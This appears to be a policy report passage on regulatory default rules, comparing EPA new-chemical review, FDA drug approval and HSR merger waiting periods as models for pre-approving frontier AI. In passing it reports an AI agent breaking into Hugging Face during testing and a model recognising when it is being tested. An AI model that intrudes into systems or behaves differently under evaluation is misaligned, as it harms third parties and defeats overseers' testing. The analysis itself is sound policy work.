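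The delaying amendment would also be harder to reproduce for frontier AI. Companies accept open-ended review because a public fight with the SEC is usually worse for them than a few weeks' delay. In October 2025, when waiting might have meant missing a favourable market or letting their half-year accounts go out of date, some chose to let their filings take effect after 20 days instead. Frontier developers trying to release before a rival are under similar pressure much of the time, so more of them would probably insist on the deadline, and the reviewer would have to be able to finish within it.

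## How new chemicals lost automatic clearance in 2016

Until June 2016, a company could start making a new chemical in the United States after a 90-day review period unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had acted against it. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, and a company must now wait for the EPA's finding, however late it comes. The two versions of the law show how one agency handled the same kind of filing with and without automatic clearance.

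### Section 5, old and new

Under section 5 of TSCA, a company must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, its uses, the planned volume and the number of people who will come into contact with it. The company must hand over the health and environmental data it already has, but it doesn't have to run new tests first.

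The review period starts once the EPA has checked that the notice is complete, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The U.S. Code lets the EPA extend the period for good cause by up to 90 days in total. The EPA must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. For a notice complete on 1 March 2027, the period would end on 29 May, or on 27 August with the full extension.

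Under the old law, the company could have started production on 30 May if the EPA had done nothing. To intervene because data were missing, the EPA also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities would reach people or the environment. It therefore needed some evidence before it could demand more. If the company formally objected to a proposed order, the order did not take effect and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

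The Lautenberg Act of 22 June 2016 requires the EPA to make a finding on every notice of a new chemical. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production at once, even before the review period ends. If the EPA finds that it does present such a risk, it must restrict or ban the chemical. When the EPA has too little information to judge, it must now issue an order that limits or bans production as far as necessary to protect people and the environment.

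The EPA must issue an order for lack of information at least 45 days before the review period ends, which leaves it only half of an unextended period to prepare the order. If the EPA misses the main deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. It still has to make a finding, and the chemical stays off the market until it does. The company can sue to force a decision, but the judge would not clear the chemical.

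The EPA must announce each notice within five working days, usually naming only the general class of the chemical. Anyone may read the non-confidential parts of the notice, but Section 5 gives outsiders no right to delay production.

### Findings, restrictions and waiting times

Before the 2016 change, the EPA made a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from further review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The dropped chemicals could then go on sale. The EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979. The EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which are restrictions agreed with the company, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices when they faced regulatory action. Together, these orders and withdrawals amount to less than 10% of all notices.

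The EPA completed 2,299 cases between the change in the law and 1 July 2025. It cleared 34% without restrictions, allowed 44% with restrictions and blocked 1%, and companies withdrew the remaining 21%. It issued orders blocking ten chemicals in fiscal year 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down nine of those orders.

Results have varied widely under the same statute. Of the cases it completed, the EPA cleared 66% without restrictions in fiscal 2019 and 19% in fiscal 2024. In roughly the first half of 2026, it found just 13 submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The legal effect of EPA silence was the same in all those years, so the default rule cannot explain the variation. How officials interpret the safety standard probably matters more.

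Reviews became much slower after 2016. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10% of its premanufacture reviews within 90 days. Before the change, the EPA handled about 1,000 submissions a year and had about 300 under review at any time, which implies an average wait of just under four months. In fiscal 2024 it completed 406 notices and exemption applications, and a month after the year ended 547 were waiting. At that rate the average wait is about 16 months, though this estimate is rough because it treats short and long reviews alike.

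| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence when the period ends | The company may start | The company must wait |
| Formal findings | About 20% of submissions | Every notice, unless withdrawn |
| Premanufacture notices received | 589 in fiscal 2015 | 167 in fiscal 2024 |
| Cases under review | About 300 | 547 on 1 November 2024 |
| Implied average wait | Just under 4 months | About 16 months |

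The new law applied at once, which immediately created part of the backlog. The EPA restarted its review of 337 pending notices, according to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. Denison (2017), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, called the backlog temporary. By the council's count, it had shrunk to 204 notices by January 2021 but had grown to 361 by June 2023. The council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 were more than a year old.

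Of the 436 notices the EPA had open on 1 July 2025, 59 were waiting for the company to provide more information and 86 for it to sign an order. An EPA regulation also lets a company suspend the review period while it gathers data or negotiates. The company has a reason to agree to the delay, since the EPA could otherwise restrict the chemical for lack of information. An issuer that files a delaying amendment with the SEC is in a similar position. A notice can therefore be a year old without the EPA formally missing its deadline, and the council's count of late cases may include some of these notices.

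### Too few staff or poor management

The EPA blames a shortage of staff and says that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. That would be true only if companies still filed as many notices as before. At the earlier rate of 20%, the 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2015 required about 118 findings. All 167 notices in fiscal 2024 required one, an increase of about 40%. Each finding may take more work than it used to, and the EPA also has old cases to clear, but the number of new notices doesn't explain a wait four times as long.

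The chemistry council attributes the fall in filings to the amended law and uncertainty about review times. Higher fees may also have contributed. The EPA raised the standard fee for a premanufacture notice from $2,500 to $16,000 at the start of fiscal 2019, and notices of all kinds fell from 413 to 202 that year, the sharpest drop in the agency's figures.

GAO accepts that the EPA is short of staff but also faults its management. In 2023 it found that the EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the people it needed. In 2025 it found that the division for new chemicals did not follow most of the practices GAO recommends for running a program. In 2023 the EPA's inspector general had also recommended regular reviews of the division's staffing and workload, and the corrective actions were still pending in November 2025, according to Mondaq.

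There is some evidence that better organisation helps. Companies that make no more than 10,000 kg of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption, which the EPA is supposed to review within 30 days. The EPA says it used existing resources to reach preliminary decisions on applications that had been waiting for months. The chemistry council agrees that exemption reviews are progressing again, but says reviews of full notices are not.

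The EPA's workforce has since fallen to about 20% below its level under President Biden, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026). The agency moved some of its research staff to the chemicals office to help with the backlog. But Congress extended the EPA's power to charge TSCA fees only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). When the EPA misses a deadline, the statute penalizes it with a refund, which takes money from an office that already lacks the staff to meet its deadlines.

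### Safer substitutes and untested chemicals

Industry argues that slow reviews can harm health as well as business, because customers keep using older chemicals while safer substitutes await review. Most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on the EPA's public list have never been evaluated for serious risks, according to GAO. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 complained of delays and six said the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. GAO did not verify all their statements, and a sample of 19 cannot represent the industry. The backlog figures also don't show how many of the waiting chemicals are safer than the ones they would replace.

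Richard Engler, who testified for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, blamed the statute's wording more than missing data. According to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), he said vague terms such as "may present unreasonable risk" lead the EPA to restrict most new chemicals, including biodegradable ones safe enough for the EPA's own list of safer ingredients.

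Health and environmental groups see the old default as the greater danger, since it let most new chemicals onto the market without a finding that they were safe, and often without test data. Their argument is strong on procedure, but the EPA's statistics don't cover how many of the dropped chemicals later caused harm. The EPA had looked at the notices for those chemicals and chosen to spend its time on others. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under Biden, defended formal review before sale at the same hearing, but she also said that about a quarter of EPA staff had left within a year.

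Republicans in both chambers circulated draft amendments to TSCA in early 2026. The House draft would let the EPA fast-track chemicals approved in certain other countries and require it to prioritize replacements for more harmful ones, according to The New Lede's *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms*. That would address industry's best argument while still requiring the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical.

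The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reports that the Senate draft would sort chemicals into tiers and exempt more of them, including those only slightly less toxic than a product already on sale. The draft would also replace the test that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with "is not likely to". The stricter wording appears to come from the exemption provisions, because the ordinary test for a full notice is already only whether a risk is likely. Suhani Chitalia of the Environmental Defense Fund objected in The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews* that the draft would stop the EPA from considering the full range of a chemical's effects.

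Congress postponed the matter before the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, and major changes are unlikely before the new Congress meets.

### How much of the delay the new default explains

Besides reversing the default, Congress tightened the safety standard in 2016. The EPA may no longer weigh a chemical's risks against the cost of restricting it, must consider vulnerable groups such as workers, and must act if information is missing, even without any other reason to. These rules would have made reviews longer and restrictions more common even if chemicals were still cleared whenever the EPA did not respond.

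The same law gave the EPA deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on sale. The agency had restricted or banned only five of these in the previous 40 years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA’s Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020). It then had to divide its chemicals budget between reviewing new chemicals and evaluating existing ones. For the first ten existing chemicals, it met the first deadline and missed all but one of the later ones.

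The new default probably still made the delay worse. Under the old rule, an official who missed a deadline might have cleared a dangerous chemical, so the office had to decide quickly which notices deserved attention. Now a missed deadline mainly hurts the company. But these figures don't show how long reviews would take if Congress had changed the default but not the standard or the EPA's other duties.

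### What a short-staffed AI reviewer would do

The EPA's record on new chemicals suggests that if frontier AI models needed prior approval and there were too few reviewers, developers would wait indefinitely. Most models would be superseded before a 16-month wait ended. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and released GPT-6.2 less than five months later. An AI office would receive far fewer filings than the EPA, so it might avoid a long queue, but only if it had enough people able to judge the tests.

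Deemed approval without enough reviewers would amount to notice-only filing with a delay, because the developer could release the model even if nobody had read the safety case. The old EPA could drop most notices quickly partly because its staff could use data on similar chemicals and computer predictions to fill gaps. A reviewer of frontier models has no comparably reliable way to predict from a description what a new model can do. (How deadlines affect the quality of a review is a separate question, on which drug regulation offers better evidence.)

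The most useful part of the 2016 law for AI may be its rule on missing information. If a developer's filing left out an important cyber test, a similar rule would require the regulator to set limits by the deadline. Until the results came in, the regulator could allow release only to a small group of partners, or only with the model's hacking abilities blocked. The EPA can enforce such limits by capping how much of a chemical a company makes. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model while it ran on the developer's own computers, but not once the public had downloaded it.

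## Drug review and the proposals to copy it for frontier AI

A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA objects. But it may not sell the drug until the FDA has approved it. People who propose "an FDA for AI" usually mean only the approval requirement, although the 30-day rule is equally part of the system.

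### Thirty days to start a trial

Before a trial, the company files an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, so the trial can begin even if the FDA doesn't respond.

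This is deemed approval, but FDA staff should still have read the application when the agency does not respond. FDA's *SOPP 8201*, an internal procedure for vaccines and other biological products, commits staff to reviewing every new application within the 30 days. An independent ethics committee must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must consent to it.

The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. Under the regulations on eCFR, an official can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the company before ordering a hold. The FDA has found that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over poor monitoring of patients.

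The FDA can impose a hold without showing that the drug is dangerous if the application contains too little information to assess the risk to the volunteers. If a similar rule covered frontier models, the analyst who noticed the missing cyber test could have blocked the imagined release without showing that the model could carry out the attack.

Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, the trial cannot proceed until the FDA lifts the order, even if the agency misses its deadline to respond. The FDA must reply, with reasons, within 30 days of receiving the company's complete answer to its concerns.

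A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider and can suggest that it consult outside experts. If the FDA proposes to terminate the application, the company has 30 days to respond, and it can ask for a hearing if the FDA rejects its response. When a trial puts people in immediate and substantial danger, the FDA can terminate the application at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

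### Approval before sale

No company may sell a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect, under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*. According to eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and then 180 days to review it. For an application that arrives on 1 March 2027, these periods end on 30 April and 27 October.

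The FDA and the applicant can agree on a longer review, and a major amendment can also extend it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines. For an entirely new drug, the usual target is now ten months from the end of the 60-day check, or six months if the drug would be a major improvement. The FDA would therefore aim to decide on the application in the example by the end of February 2028.

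If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, and a court may refuse to intervene. In 1991 the generic drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories asked a federal appeals court to order the FDA to decide on its overdue applications. The court agreed that the FDA had broken the statute's 180-day limit, but refused because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only push other companies back.

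The applicant must show that its drug is safe and that it works. The FDA can refuse approval if the tests do not show safety or if there is too little information to tell. It can also refuse if the applicant lacks "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. These studies normally compare patients who take the drug with a similar group who don't, and they have to limit bias, for example by assigning patients at random.

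When the FDA will not approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter, which lists every specific deficiency and, where possible, recommends how to fix them. The company can then resubmit the application, which starts a new review of two or six months, depending on how much the application has changed. It can also withdraw the application or ask for a formal hearing. Within 60 days of a hearing request, the FDA must either approve the drug or formally refuse it and offer the hearing. The company can appeal a final refusal to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

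eCFR also describes a safeguard against officials who call an application incomplete to avoid deciding on it. If the FDA refuses to accept an application for review because something is missing, the company can ask for an informal meeting and then insist that the FDA review the application anyway. The company risks a refusal on the merits, but at least gets a decision that it can challenge. A Chinese AI provider with a stalled registration would benefit from a similar right.

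Outsiders have far less influence. Anyone can petition the FDA, and its advisory committees hold public meetings on some drugs. But to get a court to overturn an approval, a person has to show that it injured them. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it could not show this.

| | Starting a trial | Selling the drug |
|---|---|---|
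| Silence by the FDA | The trial may begin, unless it is already on hold | The drug stays off the market |
| Time limit | 30 days | 60 days, then 180 days or a longer agreed period |
| Inconclusive evidence | The FDA may impose a hold | The FDA may refuse approval |
| The company's remedy | Reconsideration, and a hearing before termination | A hearing, then an appeal to a court |

### Why the default changes

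An early trial usually involves a few dozen people and a late one may involve several thousand, but millions may take the drug after approval. If the FDA overlooks a problem in an early trial, the damage is usually limited, because doctors watch the volunteers closely and can stop giving them the drug. In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412. The British regulator had allowed the trial, but nobody outside it had taken the drug.

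The other reason is that evidence from people doesn't exist until a trial produces it. If the FDA demanded proof of safety before the first trial, it would block the research that could supply the proof. By the time a company applies to sell the drug, it has had years to collect data, so the FDA can reasonably expect a conclusive answer.

The United States once had a form of automatic clearance for drug sales as well. Salvador's *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed over 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that their drugs were safe, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA refused it within 60 days.

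That rule nearly failed with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day period began. The company withdrew the application in 1962, after the birth defects had become known. Kelsey had turned a waiting period into something like prior approval, but a less persistent official might have let the period expire. Later that year, Congress required the FDA's express approval before sale. It did not remove automatic clearance for new chemicals until 2016.

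The same reasoning only partly supports a staged rule for AI, under which a developer could test a model with a small group of users after a short waiting period and would need approval only for general release. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk and bear most of it themselves, but a model on trial can harm people who are not taking part. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Limiting access therefore limits exposure only if the developer can contain the model and prevent its weights from being stolen.

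### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

The deadlines that came with the 1992 fees let researchers study how time pressure affects a reviewer. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the deadlines concentrated approvals in the weeks just before they expired. It then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

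The drugs approved near the deadline later had more safety problems. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and their odds of receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain because such events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a very large one.

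FDA staff wrote to the journal that the study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not show a significant difference. The authors replied that they had corrected the data and that the main pattern remained. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012), a larger follow-up, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the discussion in the last stage of a review.

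*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) provided independent support. It followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals, FDA safety announcements and new warnings of the most serious type. There were 123 such events, affecting 71 of the products (32%). After adjustment for other differences, events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved close to a deadline (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

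The same study found fewer than half as many events among products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. The FDA probably finishes quickly when an application is strong and the drug has few known risks, so this doesn't show that shorter reviews make drugs safer. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast review itself makes drugs less safe.

The findings about deadlines have a similar difficulty, because drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late decisions. Reviewers may take until the deadline to decide the hardest cases, and those drugs might have had more problems even with another three months of review. Statistical adjustment can remove only differences that the researchers measured. Warnings are also an imperfect measure of harm, because doctors find more side effects in drugs that many people take.

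Deadlines very likely change when officials decide, because approvals began to cluster only after Congress introduced deadlines. The evidence that deadlines make the decisions worse is weaker, although studies with different data and methods suggest that they do. None of these studies measures the benefit of getting good drugs to patients sooner, so they cannot show that deadlines do more harm than good.

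The drug studies show that a deadline can put pressure on a reviewer even when missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval. The FDA could always have sent a complete response letter and kept the drug off the market. If the same 30 days applied to every frontier model under deemed approval, a reviewer with a difficult case would be under at least as much pressure, because the model would be released if the review wasn't finished in time. That reviewer might approve the model too easily or object just to gain time, and we can't tell from the drug studies which would happen more often.

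### From licensing to a certificate for each model

The idea that AI models should need approval, as drugs do, spread in 2023. Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing, and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an agency like the FDA. *Frontier AI Regulation*, written that summer by Anderljung and colleagues, treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards, after governments had helped set them and required developers to register and report. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence conditional on testing and incident reports.

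None of these proposals described in detail what an applicant would do from one month to the next. *Certified Safe* does, for a hypothetical agency called the Federal AI Administration. Its main model is the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with some features of drug review. A developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, would have to pass several gates:

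1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its security and its safety measures, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. The agency must authorise the training run.
2. During training, the developer compares the model's abilities with the predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than expected, the agency can require stronger security or stop the run.
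3. Also during training, the agency draws up the list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each of them.
4. After training, the developer carries out the experiments. The agency repeats a sample of them, with full access to the model, and approves release under stated conditions if the model meets every requirement.

Requiring approval before training addresses the risks of theft and internal use. The developer's predictions give the agency something to assess before there is a model to test. A developer whose predictions are too low risks a forced pause, while one whose predictions are too high has to pay for security it doesn't need.

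Planning the experiments during training would shorten the wait afterwards. For late changes, Salvador proposes that the developer repeat a large representative sample of the earlier tests. If OpenAI had used this procedure for GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have needed another round of testing after repairing the safeguards, but not a complete new application.

Salvador names five difficulties. Developers might use a model without permission, especially inside the company, where outsiders would have trouble noticing. The agency would need a list of requirements complete enough that any model meeting all of them was safe. It would also need, for each requirement, an experiment that reliably showed whether a model met it. The computing threshold could miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computation, or catch so many harmless ones that the agency couldn't keep up. The process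 might also slow American developers so much that the country loses its lead.

The second and third difficulties threaten the scheme most, because a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. An engineer can use a stopwatch to check compliance with a rule that an aircraft's emergency lights work for ten minutes after a landing, but there is no equally direct test for a rule against helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Salvador suggests that early requirements state broader principles until regulators have more experience. That is sensible, but it would leave officials with the kind of discretion that makes approvals unpredictable.

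The comparison with aircraft is also less reassuring than Salvador suggests. He cites the very low number of deaths on US commercial flights since 2010. That figure excludes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees and certified the aircraft without fully understanding the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI agency that depended on developers for its expertise could make the same kind of mistake.

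### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2008 study of deadlines, has also examined whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto based on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and the tests give the regulator grounds for using the veto. A drug company also behaves well because it will need approval for its next product.

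The first condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a molecule that stays the same after approval, so the FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients who took it. A company that buys access to an AI model can retrain it, remove safeguards or connect it to software that makes it more capable. Nobody has established when the result becomes a different product. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies making such changes often lack the expertise and information to test them properly.

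Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers can measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. For frontier AI, experts may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can name, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

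Harm from AI can also spread in ways that harm from a drug usually doesn't. If a company abandons a drug after a failed trial, the remaining supply is unlikely to hurt anyone. A trained model is a file that someone can steal and copy, and a developer in a country with weaker rules may build something similar. One country's approval system can therefore leave its population exposed to models it never reviewed.

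The last condition is that the regulator can see whether companies have tested their products and obeyed the rules. Even the FDA has trouble with this after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Developers of AI models disclose much less than drug companies do, and some of their internal testing may never be written down.

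Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. Data centres or regulators could detect the large amount of computing power needed to train a frontier model, and the expense keeps the number of developers small. They also point out that the FDA's powers and methods took most of a century to develop, partly in response to disasters and new statistical techniques. Governments could learn from milder rules first, such as reporting requirements and incident databases, while researchers improve the tests. European drug regulators started out more lenient than the FDA and later became stricter, so competition between countries doesn't have to weaken standards.

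Some of this learning has happened since then, through the filing laws in the EU and California and through outside testing of new models. The problem of unknown harms has eased much less, and may have worsened in one respect, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests more often than its predecessor.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning has a serious weakness, because the worst harms from AI might be impossible to recover from. Drug law improved after people died from a poisoned medicine. A government that waits for comparable evidence about AI may not learn what it should have tested until an attack has killed far more people. This is a reason to give regulators some power to stop a release before the tests are as reliable as clinical trials, though it is not a basis for deciding which releases to stop.

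### The objections to pre-approval and the answers to them

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, responded with Daniel Castro's article *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Castro accepts that models able to find and exploit software flaws raise legitimate concerns, but argues that requiring official permission is the wrong remedy.

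He thinks the comparison with drugs is mistaken. A drug acts on the body, while he sees a model as an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes harmful speech after publication and rarely lets officials require approval beforehand. This is a strong argument against reviewing the opinions in a model's output, but a weaker one against testing whether an AI agent can break into a power company's computers, because the danger there lies in what the system does.

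Castro also warns about delay, since the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. That comparison is extreme, because the FDA usually aims to decide within ten months, but even ten months would be too long for models that developers may replace within half a year. Any workable system would have to do most of the review during training, as Salvador proposes, and keep the final review to weeks.

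The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. If a developer abroad publishes a model that anyone can download, an American review cannot stop criminals from using it, and the burden of review falls only on American companies. Even a temporary delay can still be useful, because during a few weeks of limited access, banks, hospitals and software companies can use the new model to find and repair their own weaknesses. Castro himself wants the country to "radically improve cybersecurity", which takes time. The delay is worth less the sooner a foreign model catches up, and it is worth little if one is already available.

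His most convincing objection is that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political, and officials can hold up its products over an unrelated dispute. He gives the example of Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department. Drug review is also open to political influence. In 2025 the FDA began offering decisions within one or two months for selected drugs that serve national priorities, one of which is affordable prices. The programme shows that quick decisions are possible, but it also lets the government reward companies for something unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

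However, the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer showed that this can happen without a formal approval system. Neither company had the protections that a drug company has when the FDA refuses its product: published criteria, a full list of deficiencies, a hearing and an appeal to a court. A statute could provide these protections. Officials might still abuse it, but a developer would have a better chance of proving the abuse.

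Castro would instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and have it continue to work with developers voluntarily. This would improve the tests, which every proposal for approval also needs. He recognises that the more important question is what happens after the government gains access, and worries that it might impose conditions through its contracts with developers. But he doesn't explain what officials should do if the centre finds a severe danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. They would have to accept the release or look for some other law that might stop it, as the Commerce Department did in June. (Bills now before Congress propose more direct answers.)

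## Merger waiting periods and the government's burden of suing

The FDA can keep a drug off the market by its own decision, but the US government has to persuade a federal judge to block a merger. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, when two large companies want to merge, the government gets a waiting period and a right to demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce the Act. Before it passed, companies often completed a merger before either agency had studied it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Even when the government later proved that a merger was unlawful, courts were often unwilling to undo it.

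### From filing to lawsuit

Both the buyer and the seller must file a notification. According to National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026), deals worth $133.9 million or less are exempt, and fees for the rest run from $35,000 to $2.46 million. Companies that close a deal without filing or waiting risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

Companies don't have to argue that their merger is harmless. According to Collins (2026), in *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, his notes for a course at Georgetown University, the merger notification form requires no market shares or legal analysis, but it does require studies of the deal that the companies prepared for their own officers and directors. A reviewer of frontier models might also learn more from a developer's internal memos than from a polished safety case.

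Under the U.S. Code, the waiting period normally ends on the thirtieth day after the agencies receive both notifications. The agencies can choose to end it early if they see no problem. They granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests for early termination in fiscal 2019, none in fiscal 2023 and 265 of 911 in fiscal 2025.

If a deal looks worrying, the FTC and DOJ agree which of them will investigate. Before the 30 days run out, that agency can send a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, waited another 30 days. Collins estimates that complying takes 8 to 38 weeks. If the companies in the example complied on 1 September, the second wait would end on 1 October. A company that finds the request excessive can petition a senior official who is not responsible for the investigation.

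By the end of the second wait, the agency must drop the matter, settle or go to court. Only a judge can extend the wait without the companies' consent. Even after the agency sues, the companies may close the deal unless a court orders them not to, according to the FTC's guide to the process.

A second request deals with missing evidence better than a simple deadline does. In the imagined AI filing, a request sent in time would have kept the model off the market until the developer answered the question about the cyber test. But the HSR Act lets agencies request information and documents, so an AI law would need to add a power to demand new experiments.

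### What the government must show

The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The government therefore has to show a real likelihood of harm, but not certainty.

The agency usually asks first for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the deal until the court has decided the whole case. The FTC must convince the judge that an injunction would be in the public interest, given the FTC's chances of winning the case and what each side stands to lose. The DOJ must meet the courts' ordinary test for injunctions, which also depends heavily on its chances of winning.

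Since a Supreme Court decision in 1963, the government has been able to create a presumption against a merger by showing that the new company would control too large a share of a concentrated market. The companies must then produce evidence that the market shares are misleading. If they do, the government must still persuade the judge, and it loses if the judge remains undecided.

In August 2025 the FTC sued to stop the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. According to the FTC, the deal would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. After a hearing of several days, the judge granted an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The case is encouraging for AI review because the judge acted on a prediction about products still in development. The FTC lost a different case in 2025, against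 the investment firm GTCR's purchase of the medical coatings company Surmodics, but the lawsuit still led the companies to sell part of a competing business.

FTC merger injunctions have traditionally lasted until a trial inside the agency. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court. An outside judge will therefore hear the whole dispute. The article also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult".

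A judge asked to stop the release of an AI model would have much less to go on. Merger cases have produced decades of precedents and a rough numerical warning sign, the market share. No test result for frontier models has that status. Congress could create a presumption, for instance against a model that reaches a set level of hacking ability, and require the developer to produce evidence that its safeguards work. Without one, uncertainty about what a model can do would favour release. (Anthropic's draft bill also requires a court order.)

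### More time by consent

The statutory periods are short for a complicated merger, and companies often give the agency more time. During the first 30 days, the buyer can withdraw its notification and refile within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. It can do this once without paying a second fee. A buyer that filed on 1 March 2027, withdrew on 30 March and refiled on 1 April would wait until Monday 3 May, because the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday. The agency gets about twice as long to decide whether it needs a second request, and the companies may avoid the much greater expense of answering one.

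After a second request, companies often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal until some time after the statutory 30 days. Collins says the extension is usually a month and can reach about three. In July 2026 the DOJ introduced a new model agreement, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes a related change, under which companies first hand over a smaller set of priority documents. The DOJ may then close the case, narrow its request or insist on full compliance.

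Companies can also refuse to extend the agency's deadline. The Merger Review Process' *Chapter V. After Responding to the Second Request* treats this as a tactical choice, since the final 30 days begin only when the companies certify that they have complied with the second request. An agency that runs out of time may sue with the evidence it has, so companies that hope to settle have a reason to wait. The delaying amendment in securities law works similarly, but an HSR agreement has an end date.

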